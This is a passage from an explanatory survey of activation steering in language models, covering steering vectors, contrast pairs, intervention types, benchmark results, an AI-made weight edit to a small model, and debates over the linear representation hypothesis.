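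The method depends on the player's actions being the main unpredictable change between frames. In a street scene, the most useful three bits might describe a passing car or a camera movement, and the code would then control the car or the camera instead. The original Genie was also slow, at about one frame per second, and kept only 16 frames in memory.

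## How are language models steered through their activations?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. The formula is the same as for the latent edit, z + a·n, but z is now the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token. CASteer and SHIFT apply the technique to image models, but researchers first used it to try to make a language model write one particular sentence.

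### Making a frozen model write a chosen sentence

Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recounts the first experiments, from 2019. The team worked with LSTMs, the recurrent networks behind most language models before transformers. They trained three sizes of LSTM on 50 million news sentences, froze the weights, and looked for a vector z that would make the model produce a given sentence x₁, …, x_T. They added z to the network's internal state at every step and adjusted it to maximise

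Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

To test the result, the model generated text from only a start marker and the finished z. With the largest network, at least 99 per cent of the tokens matched the original.

A vector could reproduce a sentence simply by storing it, so the team also tested the method on strings of random tokens. It reproduced these almost perfectly when they were up to 28 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, a random string of that length contains about 400 bits of information, so one vector can store a good deal of text directly. But real sentences were much easier to recover than random strings of similar length, which means the vectors also used what the model had learned about language.

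In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream. They called z a steering vector. The table shows how well GPT-2 reproduced sentences when they added z in different places. The score is BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words, and 100 is a perfect match.

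| Where the vector goes in | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Just before the output | 6.72 | – |

Adding z at the output works poorly because only a linear map remains after that point, so z shifts each word's score by a fixed amount and favours the same words at every step. Adding z in the middle of the network lets later layers combine it with the text so far and produce a different word each time.

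The vectors were also stable. The team ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and all eight searches succeeded for 63 of them. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average also reproduced the sentence.

### From sentences to sentiment

Nearby steering vectors had similar effects, which suggested that adding and subtracting them might work, as it had for the codes of generated faces. Subramani, Suresh and Peters computed steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews. They averaged the vectors in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new review.

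One negative review complained of bland desserts. At steering strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the model still wrote the original sentence, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it wrote that the desserts were very tasty. In the other direction, a review praising the taste of the food stayed the same up to 1.0, turned into repetitions of "bitter taste" at 1.5, and became a fluent complaint at 2.0. Across the test set, the method did about as well as an autoencoder trained for the task, and it remained competitive with only ten examples per group. Techniques borrowed from machine translation did much better, though on a different test set and with more training data.

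The method needed a separate optimisation for every sentence, including the one to be edited, so it could rewrite existing text but couldn't easily influence an open-ended answer.

### Contrast pairs

The methods of 2023 avoid this optimisation by taking the difference of means directly from the model's activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main versions:

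- Activation addition uses a single pair of prompts. It subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for the other at one layer, and adds the result at one token position during generation.
- Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs.
- Inference-time intervention works on the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. It shifts them along the difference between true and false statements, to make the model more truthful.
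- Representation engineering collects the difference vectors at each layer and runs principal component analysis on them. The first component serves as the direction.

Averaging and principal components can give very different directions. Suppose three pairs of prompts have the activation differences (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), which is what all three have in common. The sum of squares is 12 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so the first principal component, computed without subtracting the mean, is (0, 1), which reflects whatever else varied between the prompts. A principal component also has no sign, so a researcher has to find out separately which way along it means "more" of the intended trait.

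A single pair is quick to try, but every accidental difference between its two prompts goes into the vector. Averaging many pairs cancels most of these differences, as it did for hair and lighting when Radford and colleagues averaged three faces per concept. A difference that recurs in every pair stays in the vector, such as length when the polite examples are always longer than the rude ones.

### The procedure, step by step

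Most current work follows some version of this recipe:

1. Write two sets of prompts or answers, one with the property and one without, that differ as little as possible in other ways.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activation at a chosen layer. Many researchers use the last token, because a language model's attention only looks backwards and the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole text.
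3. Subtract the average for the second set from the average for the first. *Selective Steering* (2026) then divides the difference by its length, to get a direction n of length 1.
4. While the model generates, add a·n to the activation at the same layer. This can be done at one token, at all the tokens of the prompt, or at every new token as well.
5. Try several layers and strengths on prompts that were not used in step 1, and keep the combination that works best.

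A steering vector added to a token in the prompt affects later tokens through attention, but its influence may fade in a long answer. Adding the vector at every new token sustains its influence, which makes steering more reliable but also degrades the output more when the strength is too high.

### Why strong steering ruins the text

For small strengths, the effect on the output is approximately linear. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

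o(a) ≈ o(0) + a·Jv

where o is the list of scores (logits) from which the model computes the probability of each next token, v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the activation.

Suppose the model is choosing between "excellent", with a score of 2, and "bitter", with a score of 1, which gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. If each unit of strength lowers the score of "excellent" by 0.5 and raises the score of "bitter" by 0.5, the two words are equally likely at a strength of 1, and "bitter" has 73 per cent at a strength of 2. GPT-2 in the Yelp experiment always wrote the most probable word, so an edit had no visible effect until it changed which word was most probable. That probably explains why the reviews stayed word for word the same and then changed suddenly.

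The formula also shows why strength is hard to set. The scores of all the other words change too, and a word that was absurd at a = 1 can become likely at a = 10. At that strength, the linear approximation has usually failed as well. In the Yelp experiment, high strengths often made the model repeat single words or phrases. Repetition tends to cause more repetition, since each repeated word becomes part of the text that the model continues.

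Part of the damage comes from the way transformers read the residual stream. Each layer first rescales the activation to a standard length. For example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 along the first axis gives (8, 4), which is rescaled to about (0.89, 0.45). The second number falls by almost half, although only the first was edited. A large steering vector therefore weakens the other information about the text that the activation carries.

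*Selective Steering*, one of several remedies researchers have tried, preserves the activation's length, so the edit changes only its direction. In the example, this would turn (3, 4) into about (4.5, 2.2). Because the next layer rescales its input, it would compute the same result as it would without the length correction, but later layers' additions would keep their normal weight in the sum.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead splits the steering vector into a part within the range of the model's ordinary activations and a part outside it. It finds that range by recording activations on 500 varied prompts. For example, if ordinary activations vary only along the first two of three axes, the vector (2, 1, 3) splits into (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The method aims to minimise the second part. GAN inversion raised the same concern, because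 codes unlike any the mapping network produces gave worse edits.

A third approach is to steer only the prompt and let attention carry the effect into the answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the vector for this case and learns its strength at the same time, which removes the search in step 5.

### Adding, projecting out, clamping

Adding a fixed vector is the simplest intervention, but it pushes every input by the same amount, including those that already have the property. Projecting out removes whatever amount of the direction is present:

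h′ = h − (n·h) n

Clamping sets the amount to a chosen value c, whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (c − n·h) n

With a sparse autoencoder, clamping means replacing the amount fᵢ of one dictionary entry by c, which adds (c − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation.

All of these are special cases of an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) writes the change to the activation as

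δh = W₁W₂ᵀh + b

where W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices with r columns each, and r is the rank of the intervention. Setting the matrices to zero and b to a·n gives plain addition. Projecting out uses the matrix −nnᵀ with b = 0, and clamping uses the same matrix with b = c·n. The rank-one matrix n sᵀ gives something new, a push along n whose strength s·h depends on the input. ReFT, a method for training such interventions, adjusts the matrices and the constant by gradient descent. Sprocket Lab also describes a version with a small neural network in place of the matrices.

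The table applies each intervention to two activations, with n = (1, 0) and s = (0, 0.5).

| Intervention | Applied to (3, 4) | Applied to (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2n | (5, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Project out n | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Clamp to 6 | (6, 4) | (6, 0) |
| Add (s·h)n | (5, 4) | (−1, 0) |

The input-dependent version changes the first activation in the same way as plain addition but leaves the second activation unchanged. If the second number indicates that a conversation is about medicine, for instance, the edit applies only to medical conversations. However, this version requires choosing or learning s as well as n.

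### Averages, probes and trained vectors

We can also get n from a linear probe trained to tell texts with a property from texts without it, but a probe's direction suits detection better than steering. Suppose two Gaussian groups have averages that differ by (2, 0), and within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8), because it uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Steering along that direction would lower the second coordinate even though the groups' averages don't differ in it, while steering along the difference of means, (2, 0), would leave it unchanged.

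Neither method measures how the vector affects the output. A direction can separate two groups of texts perfectly even if it has no effect on later layers. Gradient descent can instead train the vector directly for its effect on the output. The simplest objective maximises the log-probability of the desired answer to each prompt while the vector is active. This is the 2019 objective, except that one vector must work for many prompts and answers instead of reproducing a single sentence.

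Steering vectors don't always need much training data. Dunefsky and Cohan, in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, optimised vectors on a single example and found that they affected behaviour on other inputs. They wanted an alternative to large sets of contrast pairs, which are often impractical to write and may contain spurious correlations. A single example can also contain incidental features, so each one-shot vector has to be tested to see how it generalises.

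Reference-free preference steering (RePS) uses a more elaborate objective. As *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes it, RePS trains on two answers to each prompt, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training aims to make the model prefer the first answer when the vector is added and the second when the vector is projected out. The same vector can then strengthen or suppress the concept.

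### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the first large benchmark for comparing these methods with one another and with prompting and fine-tuning. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's small open model, and a long list of concepts, each with a short written description. A language model judged every steered answer for whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent, on a scale from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

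3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that scores 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency gets 1.5. One that mentions the concept in every line of gibberish gets nothing, so a method can't win by turning up the strength.

Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive and did worse than even simple difference of means. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text rather than producing it. Detection is easier because it requires only that a direction correlate with the concept. Shabalin and colleagues found the same gap in their image experiments, where features were easy to interpret but often failed to change the picture.

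AxBench probably favours prompting to some extent, since its concepts can each be described in a sentence. But its results make it hard to justify using anything more complicated than prompting to get a model to write about a given topic.

Later work narrowed the gap by training vectors better. RePS, developed later in 2025 by Wu and some of the same researchers, did better than vectors trained only to make the desired answer likely. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) uses this result and a companion study, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, to argue that vectors trained by gradient descent work better than differences of means. They steer more strongly for the same loss of quality and have fewer unwanted effects on other behaviours. Part of the advantage may come from the KL term in Hewitt's training objective, which discourages changes to the model's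 output beyond the desired one. Taking a difference of means involves no such penalty.

Hewitt trained a single vector that produces four unrelated behaviours at four different strengths. It is unclear whether such a vector represents a concept at all, and the result is a practical reason to test a trained vector at every strength separately.

Sparse autoencoders look less promising as a source of steering vectors than they did in 2024, when Anthropic changed Claude 3 Sonnet's answers by amplifying individual features. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* concludes that they have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings and uses difference of means instead. Sparse autoencoders remain useful when nobody knows in advance which property to look for. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between texts, may be a better compromise, but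 their steering tests were small.

### Neurons as steering vectors

There is a source of candidate directions that needs no training at all. In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes a list of neuron activations h₁, h₂, … and adds

Σⱼ hⱼ wⱼ

to the residual stream. The vector wⱼ is a column of the layer's output matrix, and it never changes. Every neuron thus adds a fixed vector with a strength that depends on the text, which is the same operation as input-dependent steering.

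Most researchers had given up on neurons as units of meaning. Anthropic described the usual view, that each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that this view came from studying what activates a neuron without looking enough at what the neuron adds. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

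In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network. This helps explain why a vector found at one layer often works at neighbouring layers.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* steers models with neurons' output vectors. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on which passages activate them and how they affect the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

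This reverses the pattern in AxBench, where reading a concept was easier than steering with it. The reversal makes some sense because these directions come from the output side of the network. Later layers already receive a neuron's column vector during normal operation, so they are likely to respond to it, whereas a direction found in the activations may be a by-product that no later layer uses. However, a model has a fixed number of neurons, and some properties may not have a neuron that fits them.

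### Weight edits that are really steering

The neuron formula also connects steering with editing weights. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and change W by a matrix of rank one, d sᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢsⱼ. Then

(W + d sᵀ)x = Wx + d(s·x)

A rank-one edit to a layer's weight matrix W adds (s·x)d to the layer's output, where x is the input and s and d are fixed vectors. This steers the output along d with a strength that depends on the input. If s·x is zero for most inputs, the edit leaves the layer's output unchanged for them. Adding a fixed steering vector corresponds to changing the layer's bias, or additive constant, instead of W.

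A widely read experiment of November 2026 relied on this identity. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new kind of programming, in which a language model reasons about weights and rewrites them directly.

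### What Astra did to Qwen

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes an edit to Qwen step by step. Qwen's main problem was that it got stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit without a conclusion. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference between the two versions' average activations at one layer. Astra then scaled this difference to length 1 to get a loop direction u. These first steps are the standard way to make a steering vector.

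Astra then edited the output columns wⱼ of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u, and setting α = 6 reverses that component and makes it five times as large. If a column has a component of 0.2 along u and its neuron is active at 3, the column pushes the model towards looping by 0.6 before the edit and away from it by 3 after an edit with α = 6. The edit to a column has no effect when its neuron is inactive. Because every column changes by some multiple of u, the edit to each layer has rank one, with u as the direction and the multiples as the sensor.

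Astra tested variants on batches of school and competition problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random-direction control shows that the gain depends on u and doesn't come from just disturbing the model enough to break its loops. The last row suggests that a strong push from a few well-chosen neurons works better than a weaker push from all of them, although Astra changed the columns and the strength at the same time.

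Finding u took Astra 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and α took about eight hours. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. Let h be the neuron activations at one token and v the sensor, so that v·h is the strength of the push along u. The program minimises Σ|vⱼ| subject to

v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |v·h| ≤ ε at productive ones

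The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second limits the effect on normal reasoning. No v satisfied every condition, so Barry allowed violations but penalized them. Each run of the solver took about a minute. Barry also tried a direction computed from Qwen's own answers, using a simple repetition detector to label the tokens. This method involved no large model.

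| Version | MATH-500 | IFEval | GSM8K | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 7.0% | 22.9% | 14.1% | none |
| Edited by Astra | 50.9% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7% | 59.7% | 69.6% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's answers | 47.8% | 60.4% | 65.4% | 16,271 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The gain on IFEval supports the view that the edit stopped Qwen from looping and did not teach it mathematics. Astra also achieved no meaningful improvement on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and this supports the same view.

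Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, independently reached the same diagnosis, that the edit is activation steering with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training the sensor, which is good evidence that the diagnosis is right. In their tests, a direction from Astra's short synthetic texts was substantially more effective than one from Qwen's real answers. Barry's table shows a smaller difference of about four percentage points on both mathematics tests, so the advantage may depend on how one labels the real answers and chooses the sensor.

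This criticism applies only to the Qwen experiment. Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra two tasks that did not involve steering, which were to read a small network's 17,253 weights and identify the game it had learned to play, and to write game-playing networks from scratch. Even in the Qwen experiment, Astra found the fault, made the contrast pairs and tuned the edit without human help, though its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem.

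### How close steering comes to fine-tuning

Rank-one edits are a special case of a more general relation. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input by δx, because earlier layers have changed too, the new output is

(W + ΔW)(x + δx) = Wx + ΔW x + W δx + ΔW δx

For small changes the last term is negligible, so fine-tuning amounts to adding the vector ΔW x + W δx to the activation. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a first-order equivalence of this kind to choose where and how to intervene in the network. Their trained interventions came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy. The shift depends on x, so a single fixed vector can't normally match it, which may be one reason fine-tuning beat plain steering vectors in AxBench.

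Researchers can also apply the difference of means to a model's weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the original weights. This method often generalised to new kinds of input better than activation steering did before the model's general abilities began to suffer. However, it requires two rounds of fine-tuning and lacks the easy reversibility that *From Weights to Activations* (2026) identifies as a distinguishing feature of activation steering.

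## Are concepts really straight lines in latent space?

Adding the same vector to every input makes sense only if a concept has the same direction at every starting point. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks do represent concepts this way, as directions in their activation space. The hypothesis explains many experiments, and straight-line edits often work over short distances, but it does not hold in general. Language models store the days of the week on a circle, and in November 2026 Hewitt trained steering vectors whose effects do not scale or add as the hypothesis predicts.

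### Addition and scaling

Hewitt tested a version of the hypothesis that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. It has two parts:

- Composition as addition: if a text has two features, its activation contains the sum of their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger feature, or greater confidence that it is present, gives a longer vector in the same direction.

Suppose the vector for "Monday" is (2, 0) and the vector for informal style is (0, 1). An informal message about Monday then has the activation (2, 1), and an informal message that may or may not refer to Monday might have (1, 1). This example assumes that concept vectors can be scaled and added. Sparse autoencoders are based on the same assumption, since they rewrite an activation as a sum of scaled dictionary entries.

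The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature in a network is linear, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form, that some features are linear, is much harder to refute but less useful, because it doesn't specify which ones.

Researchers also mean different things by "linear". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings. A concept may be called linear because parallel vectors separate the word pairs that differ in it, such as "king" and "queen", because a linear probe can read it, or because adding a vector changes it and leaves other concepts alone. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

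### The last layer

One part of a language model is linear by design. To choose the next token, the model computes a final activation λ from the text so far, and it has a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is

P(y | text) ∝ exp( λ · γ(y) )

Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log[ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

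so the log-odds are a linear function of λ. If the difference between the token vectors is (2, 1) and λ is (1, 1), the log-odds are 3, and "queen" is about 20 times as likely as "king". Adding (0.5, 0) to λ raises the log-odds by 1 from any starting point.

This holds for any two tokens, even in an untrained network. But "woman" and "man" have to learn to differ in the same direction as "queen" and "king" through training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that training produces such shared directions, assuming that hidden yes-or-no variables generate the text. Earlier layers have no formula like the one above, but each layer reads the residual stream through a linear map, so it can easily use a feature that lies along a direction.

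### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more features than that. Superposition is the idea that a network gives its features nearly perpendicular directions and relies on few of them being active at once.

LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If ten other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a given feature is about 0.016 × √10 = 0.05, which is easy to ignore. With 1,000 active features, it would be about 0.5, half as large as a real signal.

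Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of well-trained transformers. Linsefors argues that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once.

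Superposition explains how a network could fit many features into few dimensions if those features are directions, but it is not independent evidence that features are directions.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues turned the hypothesis into definitions and theorems. They define a concept as something that can change on its own, such as the gender or language of a word. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable, because one combination would require a word to be both French and Russian.

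A concept W has a direction γ_W if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way. The dot product λ · γ_W then measures the concept, as a linear probe would. A steering vector λ_W has to change W and leave every separable concept Z alone, which means that

λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

The two vectors usually differ. For example, let γ_W = (1, 0) be the direction for female words and γ_Z = (1, 1) the direction for French ones. Adding (1, 0) to the activation makes the output more female and more French. Adding (1, −1) makes it more female by the same amount without changing the language, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

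Training does not determine the angles between these directions. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles. The ordinary cosine similarity between two concept directions may therefore be meaningless.

Park and colleagues' solution is to measure angles with a causal inner product, under which separable concepts are always perpendicular. To find one, they assume that the value of one concept in a random vocabulary word gives little information about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Several inner products satisfy this assumption, and they use the simplest:

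⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. It also converts a measuring direction into a steering vector:

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

In the example above, suppose the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying this by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the steering vector that left the language unchanged.

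The team tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the difference between the vectors of two paired words aligned much more closely with the average difference for the other pairs than random differences did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When the team steered the model's continuation of "Long live the" towards female words, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" then dropped out of the top five. Steering gender did not change the relative odds of "King" and "king", so capitalisation was unaffected.

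The account has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the account needs pairs of single tokens with opposite values, which don't exist for a concept like truthfulness, and that one pair may fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Neither this extension nor the original tests settle what happens in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

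A more serious objection, from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, is that the perpendicular directions in both studies appear almost everywhere, even where the theory doesn't predict them. This is unsurprising in thousands of dimensions, where even random directions are nearly perpendicular. The steering tests are therefore better evidence for the theory than the angles are.

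### Evidence from probes and edits

The first evidence was the arithmetic with word vectors that Radford and colleagues later tried on faces. Researchers have since used linear probes to read many properties from language models and similar networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites probes for the positions on an Othello board, for longitude and latitude, and for the years in which people were born and died. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across topics and datasets. That is stronger evidence than success on a single topic, where a probe might rely on particular words. Many successful edits that add a fixed vector also support the hypothesis.

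But a probe may read information that later layers never use, and small edits can succeed even when a concept isn't linear, because a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Large edits are a better test, and they work less well. GAN faces became distorted when edits moved them far from the boundary between two groups, and language models began to repeat themselves at high steering strengths. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results for image generators and treats linear steering as a fast approximation valid only locally.

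### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features, which need more than one dimension. A feature counts as irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude, for instance, can be two separate features if they vary independently, and so can two dog breeds that never occur together.

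To find such features, the team grouped the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

If concepts lie on a circle, no fixed vector can represent "one step later" for all of them. Suppose a model placed winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The step from winter to spring is (−1, 1). Adding that vector to summer gives (−2, 1), which is far from autumn.

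A model can contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle. They moved the activation to the circle's point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation with one from a question about that other day.

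In another test, moving the activation to points inside and outside Mistral's circle indicated that the angle encodes the day. The activation's position also reflected the time of day, shifting towards Tuesday for "very late on Monday" and towards Sunday for "very early on Monday".

This is good evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction. It doesn't affect most of the rest of the hypothesis, since the circle lies in a plane and an activation could still be the sum of a point on the circle and other features. Engels and colleagues propose this revised version of the hypothesis. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

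### Position stored as magnitude

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a vector as they go, provide a different counterexample. Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence of tokens, and the networks encoded each token's position by the order of magnitude of its vector instead of by a direction (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

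Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The digits 4, 7 and 2 can share one axis as 4 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 4.72. Scaling this number doesn't make one digit more intense, and no direction contains only the second digit. To edit a token, Csordás and colleagues had to learn a scaling factor for each position.

These networks contradict the hypothesis more strongly than a circular feature does, because their features don't occupy separate flat subspaces. However, they were small and trained only to copy, so they are better evidence of what networks can learn than of what large language models usually learn.

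### One vector, four behaviours

Hewitt wanted counterexamples from common language models and ordinary steering tasks, such as making an answer more negative in tone. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction v together with four strengths a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. Adding a₁v steered the model towards only the first of four tasks, adding a₂v towards only the second, and so on. If scaling a direction changed only the intensity of a concept, the different strengths would have produced more or less of the same behaviour.

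The second experiment tested whether adding two steering vectors combines their behaviours, as the hypothesis implies. Hewitt trained a vector v₁ for one task and v₂ for another so that their sum, v₁ + v₂, steered for an unrelated third task.

Such vectors are possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. If r stands for the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, the function

r(a − 1) − 2r(a − 2) + r(a − 3)

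is 0 at strengths 1, 3 and 4 and rises to 1 at strength 2, so three neurons are enough to react to one particular strength. A single neuron that computes r(x + y − 1.5) can react to a sum, since it gives 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 for (1, 1). A real model has many thousands of neurons, and gradient descent can search for a vector that triggers the right ones.

One objection is that Hewitt chose the effects first and then optimised vectors to produce them, so the vectors may not correspond to anything the model represents when it processes ordinary text. On this view, a fairer test would use difference-of-means vectors or vectors from a sparse autoencoder.

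Hewitt replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and notes that trained vectors give better steering results. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

The second part of this reply is weak because a vector can steer well through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. But the demand for a definition is fair. The hypothesis is that each concept has a direction, and its defenders can say that v₁ and v₂ were never the directions of the first two concepts. In that case, a successful edit is not enough to identify a concept's direction, although researchers often treat it as enough.

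*Behavior Is Not Representation* provides independent evidence for this last point. Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four methods and five layers, and decomposed each vector with a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no better than chance. This may be partly because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct whole activations, not the differences between them. Either way, a vector's effect was a poor guide to the features it contained.

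Hewitt's experiments therefore refute the idea that a direction has one meaning at every strength and in every combination. They do not refute the weak form of the hypothesis, as Hewitt acknowledges, and they don't show how often ordinary activations behave like these trained vectors. Given the second experiment, researchers should also test combinations of vectors, not only different strengths.

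### Following the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, an edit can follow the curve instead of moving in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of path. A manifold is a curve or surface, which may be bent, inside a larger space. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

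Linear steering moves from one average h₀ to another h₁ in a straight line:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering first finds the positions u₀ and u₁ of the two points along the curve and moves between those:

h(t) = s( (1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁ )

where s converts a position on the curve back into an activation. If the seven days were spaced evenly around a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint of the arc stays at distance 1, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

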